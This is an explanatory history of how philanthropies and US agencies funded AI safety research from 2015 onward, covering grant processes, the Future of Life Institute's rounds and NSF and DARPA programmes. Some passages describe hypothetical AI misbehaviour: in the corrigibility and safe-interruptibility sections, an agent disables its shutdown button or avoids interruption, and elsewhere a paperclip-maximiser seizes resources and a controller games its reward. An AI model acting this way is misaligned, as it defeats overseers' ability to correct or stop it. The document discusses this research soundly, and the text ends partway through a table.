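# Government and Philanthropic Funding of AI Safety Research, 2015 to 2022

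## Funders and vocabulary before 2015

AI safety is research that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Between 2015 and 2022, American philanthropists and federal agencies funded this research or closely related work. Philanthropists, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used the term mainly for risks from future systems more capable than any that then existed. Federal agencies tended to use other words, such as "assurance" and "explainability", and focused on nearer-term uses in military vehicles, aircraft, and automated decisions about people. The two most prominent agencies were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research across the sciences.

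Government and philanthropic funders both wanted machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, to keep working when conditions change. The two groups had different habits for choosing researchers, which affect who gets paid and who never applies. Those habits were in place well before the money for AI safety arrived.

### How funders choose researchers

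Many foundations rely on the judgement of their own staff, and a grant may begin without a public invitation. Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process at Open Philanthropy, described it in *Our Grantmaking So Far* as the foundation prepared to expand its giving in 2016. A program officer, ideally a specialist who already knows the people in a field, hears of an opportunity or looks for one. The officer asks the potential grantee some basic questions (what different sums would accomplish, who else might fund the work, what could go wrong) and takes the answers to senior staff, who must agree before the foundation expresses "strong interest". The two sides then work out the details, and senior staff must sign off a second time to approve the grant. The foundation, not the grantee, writes up the case for the grant. Toner thought that many other foundations had a broadly similar process.

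She argued for keeping the number of decision-makers small because a few well-informed people can back long-term bets that lack easily checked evidence. If a person or organisation looked strong enough, the foundation did not want to worry much about whether the particular idea looked strong too. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy had adopted a rule that specified how far to trust its officers. Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, they only had to be able to imagine supporting it if they knew more, and up to 10% was at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks. Open Philanthropy has defended the approach by arguing that officers who must persuade others end up recommending what they can easily justify rather than what they think best. The approach disadvantages researchers outside an officer's network, who have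 no application form or deadline.

NSF's process starts with a public call for proposals. Foundations that issue such calls use the term "request for proposals," DARPA uses "broad agency announcement," and NSF uses "solicitation." NSF describes a solicitation as covering a focused topic and normally staying open for a limited time. Researchers write a full proposal, and a program officer sends it to outside experts, usually three to ten according to an edition of NSF's review rules from after 2014. The reviewers judge its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The officer then recommends an award or a refusal, and a division director normally makes the final scientific decision. Applicants receive the reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

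Officers have some discretion, and NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* lists factors that the agency may weigh besides the reviews, including building capacity in a new and promising area. But NSF funded only 22% of proposals in fiscal 2013, down from 31% in fiscal 2001, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *NSF Merit Review Process* (2014). In this competition, a topic with few recognised experts of its own had to persuade reviewers from neighbouring fields.

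DARPA runs no laboratories and acts more like a customer. About 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year, which goes mainly into contracts with companies, universities and other research bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal 2020 industry performed 62% of the work and universities 18%. Managers typically stay for three to five years. They devise programs, lead the selection of teams and set milestones before the work starts. They may consult peer reviewers but need not, whereas their counterparts at NSF generally inherit existing programs and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings. DARPA's leadership must agree to start or stop a project, but a failing project can end quickly and its money can go elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service also notes a concern that, because current and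 former managers identify new managers, the agency may keep drawing on a single network of researchers.

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme under way in 2014, followed this pattern closely. It began in August 2012 and aimed to produce vehicle software that hackers could not break into. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that Rockwell Collins led an air team of Boeing, the Australian research body NICTA, the software firm Galois and the University of Minnesota. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe three phases of 18 months, each ending in a test by an outside "Red Team" of professional penetration testers. At the start, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious security holes in every vehicle. It could, for instance, cut a quadcopter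 off from its operator in mid-flight and take control of it. The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. At the end of the first phase, the Red Team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not get in.

### The shared terms

Funders of all three kinds came to use a shared vocabulary. TaxiNet, a camera system that steers a taxiing aircraft, can illustrate all of these terms. Boeing developed it for a later DARPA programme, and engineers have tested it extensively. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A camera on the right wing takes a picture. A neural network, which is a program that engineers tune on example images until its outputs are close to correct, estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the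 centreline. A handwritten controller turns those two numbers into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues wrote this as a formula, □(CTE ≤ 1.5), where CTE (cross-track error) is the distance from the line in metres and the square means "at every moment". *Verification* means checking, by proof where possible, that a system meets a requirement written in this way. A proof for TaxiNet would have to cover every picture that the camera could take, so the researchers instead searched for violations in a flight simulator. They let the aircraft start up to 8 metres off the line, so they relaxed the requirement to give it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The aircraft met this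 relaxed requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

A single failed run disproves the claim that a system always meets its specification, but successful runs cannot prove it. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) modelled the same system mathematically as a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each to the next. Such conclusions are only as reliable as the model of the camera and the network.

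*Validity* concerns whether a system that meets its specification also behaves as people wanted. The relaxed requirement for TaxiNet does not ensure this, since an aircraft could run onto the grass in the third second, return to the line by the ninth, and still pass. Software engineers had known the distinction for decades. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm, in 1984, with the questions "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The Future of Life Institute posed nearly the same questions to AI researchers in its 2015 call.

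*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It overlaps with validity but matters most for systems that choose actions to reach a goal, whereas TaxiNet's network only estimates a position. If engineers replaced the handwritten controller with one that learned by trial and error to maximise a score for closeness to the centreline, it might learn to stop on the line and stay there. This could happen without any part malfunctioning, because the score didn't include the aircraft's need to get somewhere.

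*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train a system and the data it receives in use. TaxiNet was trained on a finite set of images, which could not cover every variation in light, weather and camera condition. Fremont and colleagues found that it worked well in the late morning but failed consistently in the early morning, and that it veered off the runway where a second runway crossed the first and obscured the markings. When they replaced the network's mistaken estimates with the true positions and reran the failed cases, every run succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. They then retrained the network on the same number of images, taken across a wider range of times, weather conditions and positions. Success rose to 82%, and in a variant of the method only 0.6% of runs left the runway. The crossing still caused failures, so they turned to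 training sets that over-represented it.

*Explainability* is the ability of a system to give a human user reasons for its outputs. TaxiNet gives no reasons, so when its performance fluctuated on clear afternoons, the researchers had to guess at the cause. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow moving across the picture, and when they reran the simulator without shadows, the fluctuations disappeared. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a taxiing network that mistook a runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it, at least 10 metres off course. With the marking out of view, the aircraft finished its run safely. A pilot on board would have seen the drift but would not have known why it was happening.

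*Assurance* is the broadest of these terms. It covers evidence, gathered before and during use, that a system is safe and meets its specification. Proofs, simulator runs and monitoring on the taxiway could all contribute.

*Fairness*, in machine learning, is the property that a system's errors or decisions do not wrongly disadvantage a group. A camera system that only follows a painted line has nobody to treat unfairly, but one that also has to spot ground crew might miss workers with darker skin more often than others. One formal criterion would require equal miss rates for the two groups. Another would require that alarms be equally likely to be correct for both groups. A system can satisfy one and fail the other, so calling it fair is ambiguous unless the criterion is specified.

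### Two research traditions in 2014

In 2014, research on the dangers of highly advanced AI was confined to a few small institutes with private donors. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives figures for two of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on smarter-than-human AI, raised $1,237,557 that year, slightly less than in 2013, when one unusually large gift brought in about $525,000. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about £700,000 ($1 million) in 2013. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston were too new to have figures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was a major donor to MIRI and helped to found both of the new institutes.

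The most detailed statement of their concern was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Oxford institute. Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from human level to far greater intelligence, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. He argued that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead such an agent to seize vast resources to fulfil it. In one of his illustrations, an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe. As with the aircraft parked on its centreline, the failure comes from pursuing a precise but flawed goal too well, rather than from misunderstanding the makers.

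Open Philanthropy found the argument plausible but highly speculative, and it listed places where the reasoning might fail. The scenario requires an AI with very broad competence that also acts as an agent, choosing among actions by their likely consequences. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in 2012 that advanced AI tools that are not agents might come first and change the situation substantially. A sudden leap is also uncertain, since chess programs took decades to go from competing with strong players to beating every human. The foundation concluded that the stakes justified preparation anyway. Mainstream computer scientists had paid the matter limited attention, and MIRI's work relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine-learning research did. In early 2014, however, GiveWell staff interviewed three professors of computer science,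 Tom Mitchell, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich, and Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, voiced concerns similar to Bostrom's.

The government-funded tradition was older and dealt mostly with software that people write by hand. Its most exacting branch was formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. For decades, researchers could verify only programs too simple to be useful. As evidence that this had changed by 2014, Fisher and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system core whose designers proved that it does exactly what its specification says, and CompCert, a compiler that provably preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Automated solvers had also become much faster. The best solver of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 logic problems from one benchmark set, while the best solver of 2011 took about 40 seconds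 on the same machine.

HACMS applied these tools to the quadcopter. Its air team produced some 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved that the software ignores any message that is malformed or lacks authentication, and that it eventually acts on any valid message that reaches it. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Such proofs did not carry over easily to a system like TaxiNet, because nobody can define what a centreline looks like in the rain as exactly as a programmer can define how software should handle messages.

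Most safety-critical software instead earned approval through certification, in which engineers follow rigorous standards during design and then test the system to show that it complies. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* identifies two assumptions behind that practice: a human operator is usually in the loop, and the system stops learning once it enters service. Human factors research dealt with the operator, studying how people monitor machines, when they trust them and how well they take over after a failure.

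Research on fairness had a third origin, in computing, law and civil rights. Early researchers studied whether automated decisions in areas such as credit and hiring discriminated against legally protected groups.

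## The Future of Life Institute's grant rounds of 2015 and 2018

The first open competition for AI safety grants grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI researchers discussed the field's opportunities and dangers. The Institute was then less than a year old and run entirely by volunteers. That month it also issued an open letter calling for research on how to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as capable. The signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. Elon Musk then gave the Institute $10 million. According to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the breadth of agreement among researchers prompted his donation.

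### The call

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) called for proposals within weeks of Elon Musk's donation. It offered about $6 million of his money for projects of up to three years, beginning that September. A small team could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000, and a new centre for AI policy for up to $1.5 million. The Institute would fund work on making AI more robust or beneficial, but not work that only made it more capable. It gave priority to research that would still matter if AI greatly exceeded its current abilities. Near-term problems qualified too, if solving them looked like a first step towards long-term solutions.

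The computer science part of the call was divided into verification, validity, security and control. It phrased the first two much like Boehm's two questions. Security meant preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating a system, and control meant keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. For TaxiNet, somebody painting a false centreline would be a security problem, and whether a pilot could take over in time would be a control problem.

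Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the longer list of research questions that the Institute had released with the call. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, had voiced concerns like Bostrom's to GiveWell in 2014. Daniel Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and helped run the competition, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was the Future of Life Institute's president. They covered the four headings twice, first for near-future systems and then for much more capable ones. On verification, they noted that someone proving ordinary software correct knows what machine it will run on, but a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, so the most one can prove may be that the robot acts correctly given the information it has. On control, they worried that, in the long term, a system choosing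 actions to complete a task would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot complete the task once it is off.

The Institute expected to spend very roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics combined, and 15% on education. It also capped overhead, the charge a university adds to a grant for buildings and administration, at 15%. American universities commonly charge federal agencies half of a project's direct costs or more. At a 50% rate, $100,000 of research would cost a funder $150,000, but under the cap it would cost at most $115,000. The cap left more of Musk's money for research, but some applicants had to ask their universities for an exception to the usual rate.

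In the same document, the Institute said it wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone because it was long-term, non-commercial, speculative or outside the mainstream. It acknowledged that some overlap with other funders was inevitable, but said that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for NSF, DARPA or corporate research budgets, "and vice versa". It promised confidential expert review of the kind that the major American science funders use, but set fewer formal requirements for applicants. The Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* stated, in its answers to applicants' questions, that a principal investigator needed no conventional academic credentials and that independent researchers could apply.

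### Choosing the winners

Applicants had until 1 March 2015 to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting some $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. A panel met in late June, and the Institute named 37 winners on 1 July. About one applicant in eight succeeded, compared with 22% of proposals to the NSF in fiscal 2013, and the awards totaled about 7% of the money requested.

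Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start, hoping to add money if good proposals would otherwise be turned down. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how it came to contribute $1,186,000. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Around May the foundation told the Institute to expect at least $1 million, and it settled the exact figure at the June panel meeting.

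Part of the problem was the terms of Musk's gift, which released $2 million in each of three years. Most applicants wanted the same sum in every year of their project, and all the winners started together. If the panel chose only three-year projects, it could commit $2 million a year and spend all $6 million. If it instead gave $200,000 to one-year projects, it would have $1.8 million a year for three-year projects, and $200,000 would go unspent in each of the second and third years. The panel would then spend $5.6 million in total, with two dollars of later money left unspent for every dollar given to a one-year project.

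Open Philanthropy's grant had no such schedule, so it could pay for short projects without leaving money unused. Lempel also helped revise about ten budgets so that, for example, a team that had asked for $150,000 over one year could take $50,000 a year for three years. Many of the applicants the foundation approached agreed to extend their projects in this way.

Open Philanthropy influenced the selection of grants as well as helping to fund them. Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals at the end of the first round. Ten advanced, which Open Philanthropy thought probably wouldn't have happened without him, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy disclosed that five applicants had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of its analysts was a research associate, and that a former director of MIRI, which submitted two proposals, had joined its staff. It also praised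 the panel for favouring neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community. The open call and outside reviewers let in people whom a program officer would probably not have met, but people the funders already knew also applied and won grants.

### $7 million and $6.5 million

The Institute has given two totals for the 2015 round. *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) describes the 37 teams as "recommended for funding" and says the Institute plans to pay them about $7 million over three years. That is consistent with the round's funding of $7,186,000, made up of $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later record of the completed programme, gives the sum awarded as $6.5 million.

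The gap most likely exists because the first figure was a planned amount. The Institute paid multi-year grants one year at a time, and it had warned applicants that a committee would read their annual reports and would probably end some grants and shrink others. A few such reductions would account for half a million dollars.

### Who got the money

The largest award by far was the only centre grant, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* as $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a joint Oxford and Cambridge venture on long-term AI policy. Four awards for meetings and teaching came to $448,807, including $180,000 for a series of workshops on controlling autonomous machines and $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted high school students. The remaining $5 million or so went to 32 project grants, averaging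 a little under $160,000 each.

| Subject | Awards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning human preferences and ethics | 8 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Owain Evans (Oxford), Vincent Conitzer (Duke) |
| Proof and guaranteed reasoning | 4 | Alex Aiken (Stanford), $100,813 |
| Behaviour in unfamiliar conditions | 4 | Thomas Dietterich (Oregon State), $200,000 |
| Design of advanced or interacting agents | 5 | Benja Fallenstein (MIRI) |
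| Explanation; security | 2 | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon); a University of Melbourne project |
| Forecasting and strategy | 5 | Bostrom's centre, $1,500,000; AI Impacts, $49,310 |
| Law, ethics and economics | 5 | Heather Roff on weapons; Peter Asaro on liability |
| Meetings and education | 4 | $448,807 in total |

A few projects could fit in more than one row. By this count, 23 of the 37 awards were technical, which puts computer science at or somewhat above the expected half of the money. The centre received about 21% of the total, close to the share the Institute had planned for policy. Education received 6% instead of the planned 15%.

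The project grants were at the low end of what the Institute had advertised. Aiken's award, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, was just over the $100,000 minimum. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported $49,310 for a project on when human-level AI might arrive, enough with another small grant to pay a part-time researcher for about a year. The small size of the grants was partly deliberate. After the first round, on the reviewers' advice, the Institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance.

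### What the projects tried to do

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person act and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Russell's team proposed to turn this into a game with two players, a human and a robot, who share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ stands for what the human cares about. Only the human knows θ, so both players gain when the human teaches it to the robot.

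Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published this as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2016. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone who considered only the immediate value would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would conclude that the person wanted staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. A person who knows that the robot is watching should therefore sometimes act differently from one who is working alone, and a robot that assumes the person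 is acting as if alone will misinterpret their choice.

Evans, at Oxford, worked on a different weakness. Algorithms of this kind usually assume that people choose the best available action, but people procrastinate, give in to impulses and plan routes less well than Google Maps does. A machine that assumed perfect planning might conclude that a driver stuck in traffic enjoys it. Russell made the same point in his proposal about humanity's failure to cure cancer, which is not evidence that people don't care about the disease. Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, took a third approach, in which a system does what a human operator would have done in its place. This saves the operator's time, but it is only as safe as the system's predictions of the operator. All three approaches were still limited to theory and small artificial problems.

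Fallenstein's project at MIRI included work on "corrigible" agents, which do not resist their programmers' attempts to fix mistakes in their goals. Such agents are hard to design. Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 10 and being shut down at 0, and its programmers can press a button to shut it down. If it expects them to press the button, it gains by disabling the button. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 12, it gains by provoking them into pressing the button. At exactly 10, it is indifferent, so it has no reason to resist shutdown but also no reason to keep the button working.

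*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper from the programme by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, gives a partial answer for a simpler kind of system, a learning agent that a human operator sometimes stops. Such an agent may learn to avoid the places where people interrupt it. Armstrong and Orseau showed that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, avoids this problem under idealised conditions. It scores each action by what would follow if the agent behaved as well as possible from then on, so interruptions do not lower the score. The result does not cover an agent that can reason about its stop button and plan around it, the case that worried MIRI.

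Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon worked with mobile service robots that do errands for people inside buildings. The team planned to mine the robots' logs so that people could question a robot about its actions and correct it. Two 2016 papers developed "verbalization", which converts a robot's route into a spoken or written account, with more or less detail depending on who is asking. The routes were relatively easy to put into words because programmers had given the robots explicit maps and plans, which a neural network such as TaxiNet's lacks.

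The Future of Life Institute's *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* records a $200,000 grant to Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society. He wanted systems that recognise what he called "unknown unknowns", things their designers never anticipated. One tool was conformal prediction, in which the system measures how strange a new case looks compared with cases whose answers are known. With 99 known cases, for example, the system takes each possible label, counts how many known cases look at least as strange as the new case would under that label, adds one, and divides by 100. It keeps every label that scores above a threshold, perhaps 0.05. If the new case would look stranger than all 99 under every label, each label scores 0.01 and the system keeps none. It can then decline to answer and ask a person.

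The usual guarantee, that the method keeps the correct label at least 95% of the time, holds only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, and Dietterich's team proposed to build the strangeness score from anomaly detectors so that the method would handle new kinds of object better. The team wanted systems that act to first rule out actions with unsafe outcomes, then choose the most useful of the rest.

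Two other projects tackled distribution shift by training models for worst-case conditions. Ordinary training picks the model h with the lowest average error on the data at hand. A Stanford team proposed to solve min_h max_P E_P[error of h], where P ranges over a family of plausible conditions, to find the model with the lowest error under the worst of them. A group at the University of Illinois at Chicago trained against the most unfavourable data consistent with past experience. Both methods depend on choosing the family of conditions well. If it is too narrow, it misses the shift that happens, and if it is too broad, the model becomes too cautious to be useful.

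Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Diplomats and campaigners were using the phrase in talks about autonomous weapons, and the Institute had included it in its call. The phrase leaves open what counts as meaningful. A soldier who approves every target a computer suggests, for example, has little real control. In a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 tried to set out what meaningful control requires: predictable and reliable technology, a commander who knows what the weapon will do and in what surroundings, people who can intervene in time, and someone who answers for the result. Their work was for lawyers and diplomats, and by asking about responsibility they reached the same requirements as the engineers.

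### The review of 2017

*April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews Open Philanthropy's contribution after a year and a half. The foundation saw the grant as field-building, meaning spending to enlarge a research community rather than to buy a particular result, and admitted that success of that kind is hard to measure. The review is fairly critical, but its judgements came largely from two insiders. Lempel had worked on the grant, and Dewey had helped to run the competition and had since become the foundation's program officer for AI risk. Staff of the Future of Life Institute also read the review before publication.

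The Institute reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The first figure is slightly too high. The Institute's list of publications also has 43 entries, but some are working papers and one is a technical report from 2013, two years before the first grant. The list does include papers from several of the main machine-learning conferences, so the subject had reached an audience well beyond the small institutes of 2014. One of the workshops, on reliable machine learning "in the wild", took place at one of those conferences in June 2016. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford organised it with Dietterich, two MIRI researchers and others, and Open Philanthropy singled it out as good for the field. Russell and two colleagues taught a graduate course at Berkeley on AI that is compatible with human interests.

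About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when the foundation decided to contribute. By the time of the review, six of these seemed to have gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Across the whole round, Dewey thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. The foundation might have funded nine others itself, and it thought those nine were unlikely to have happened otherwise. It was less impressed by the six policy and strategy projects. It thought that some of these, and eight projects by people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, would probably have gone ahead anyway. The foundation had low confidence in all these judgements because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

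These estimates also bear on the Institute's claim that it was filling a gap left by NSF and DARPA. The foundation thought in 2015 that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, though it did not say where. Several of the technical projects, such as Veloso's on explanation and Dietterich's on anomalies, addressed problems that a defence or science agency could easily want to solve. The review mentions signs that the call had some influence on later NSF and DARPA programmes, which would hardly have been possible if their subjects were as far apart as the Institute supposed.

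The small budgets surprised the reviewers. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. That amount can extend a laboratory's existing research but seems unlikely to start a new line of work. Open Philanthropy had also noticed in 2015 that the long application, the modest sums and the pressure to ask for less made applying unattractive to busy researchers, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds.

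It suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners. Only two of the 37 projects centred on it. A small one examined whether such networks could learn moral concepts. The other studied how to predict when an object-recognition network would make a mistake, after researchers had found that changes to an image too slight for people to see could sharply raise such a network's error rate. Some applicants doubted that existing technology would matter in the long run. One project on setting priorities, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, was based on the expectation that future superintelligent systems would have different designs from those in use. The round therefore spent little on the methods that turned out to need the most attention, because deep learning has since become the basis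 of nearly all the most capable AI systems.

The foundation had also become somewhat more concerned that researchers could describe a project in the language of safety and then do the work they would have done anyway. In its advice to applicants, the Institute had called this practice "fishing for money" and promised not to fund such proposals, or to renew any that were funded by mistake. The rule was hard to enforce because the call welcomed near-term work that might be a first step towards something larger, and almost any study of reliability can be described that way. A grant worth less than the cost of one student also made relabelling more tempting, since a researcher could accept it without changing course.

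### The round of 2018

The Institute had always intended to hold further rounds, and in July 2015 it set aside the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas looked most promising. It limited its second competition, in 2018, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could match people across most kinds of thinking. That July it announced ten grants totaling about $2 million.

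The 2018 round required proposals to be relevant to far more capable AI, which in 2015 had only given them priority. A study of trading algorithms and market crashes that was funded in 2015 would have needed a stated connection to AGI to qualify in 2018. The new rule restricted the kind of AI studied, not the academic discipline, so the winners still included mathematicians, computer scientists and a political scientist, Allan Dafoe of Oxford, who studied how governments might manage advanced AI.

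Two people, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Evans, won grants in both rounds, and Ermon's projects show the change well. In 2015 he proposed algorithms that would certify the accuracy of each probability they calculated, a project that a driverless car company might have sponsored. His 2018 project was on value alignment and on inferring the goals of several agents at once from their behavior. Evans worked on human preferences in the first round. In the second, he studied whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small pieces for helpers who each see only their own piece, as a possible way to supervise systems more intelligent than their supervisors.

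## Early contact between philanthropic and government programmes, 2015 to 2016

The Future of Life Institute expected to fund work that NSF and DARPA would not, but federal officials were soon writing about some of the same problems. The best-documented contact began with the Institute's open letter of January 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's 2017 review, the letter was part of the reason Hector Munoz-Avila, a program director at NSF, contacted Stuart Russell. Russell then argued for including language like that of the Institute's grant call in an announcement from NSF's Robust Intelligence programme. NSF published the announcement on 28 August 2015, eight weeks after the Institute named its grant winners.

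### NSF's letter of August 2015

NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* (2015) invited proposals on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" systems. NSF argued that a robust system has to recognise its limits, predict its own breakdown and act accordingly. It thought the usual measures, such as the share of pictures a program classifies correctly, gave a very incomplete idea of how useful a system would be in practice. For example, TaxiNet's average accuracy over a day would hide its failures in the early morning.

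NSF listed five topics: measuring uncertainty, self-diagnosis, ensuring good behaviour after deployment, self-inspection and repair, and changing a system's behaviour when it does not act as expected. A version of TaxiNet with these abilities would attach a margin of error to each position estimate. It would detect the margin growing at dawn, identify the light as the cause, and slow down or hand over to a pilot.

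Several of these ideas match headings in the Institute's call. NSF wanted systems to "behave as intended", which is close to what the Institute called validity. NSF also mentioned inputs manipulated by an adversary, which the Institute covered under security. Its interest in correcting systems already in use overlaps with the Institute's heading of control, but the Institute wanted people to keep control of systems, while NSF mostly wanted systems to monitor themselves. NSF left out the Institute's priority for research relevant to far more capable AI. The words "safety", "control" and "beneficial" do not appear in its letter. "Robust" does, but it was already in the name of NSF's programme.

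The letter also set aside no money for these proposals. They would compete with everything else sent to the Robust Intelligence programme, and NSF could return any that did not fit the programme without review. Dietterich's project on systems that recognise unfamiliar cases would have suited either funder, but at NSF it would have competed with proposals on language, vision and robotics, rather than only with other safety proposals as it did at the Institute.

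Open Philanthropy concluded from this episode that academics such as Russell might have more influence on federal calls than it had expected. One official's approach to one professor supports only a modest version of that claim. It is also better evidence for the effect of the open letter than of the grants, since Open Philanthropy was unsure whether Munoz-Avila's approach was related to the call. NSF attributed the letter to growing interest among the researchers it already funded.

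### The 2015 grants and DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Open Philanthropy also thought that DARPA's Explainable AI programme might be related to the interest and press coverage around the 2015 call, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and the research began in 2017, which is consistent with a link but doesn't establish one. Someone planning the programme in spring 2015 could have read the open letter but not the list of winners, which came out in July.

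A strong link is less likely because explanation was not one of the four headings in the computer science part of the Institute's call, and only one of the 37 awards, Veloso's, was mainly about it. A simpler account is that both funders reacted to the spread of deep learning, whose results users could not interpret. A named DARPA official who had consulted a grantee, or a planning document that mentioned the Institute, would strengthen the case for a link, but Open Philanthropy offered neither, so the suggestion remains possible but unsupported.

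### The workshop in Pittsburgh

DARPA officials and the Institute both attended a workshop on AI safety and control in June 2016, after DARPA had formulated its programme. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held it with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as part of a series of public AI workshops it had announced that May. The university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the example of a driverless car going through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organisers wanted AI researchers, people who build applications and specialists in assurance to work together. They did not list researchers on long-term risk as a separate group.

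Some of those researchers took part anyway. The programme in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute as a speaker at a technical meeting on 27 June, the day before the public workshop. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, spoke in the next session with Robert Rahmer of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The 17 speakers on the public day included two of the Institute's grantees, Veloso and Dietterich, and officials from IARPA and NSF. John Launchbury of DARPA and Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University, who later co-wrote the account of HACMS, also spoke that day. Nobody from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute spoke on either day.

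### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Several speakers at the workshop cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which had just been published. The paper set out research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of the six, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, advised Open Philanthropy, and a third, Paul Christiano, held one of the Institute's 2015 grants.

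They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
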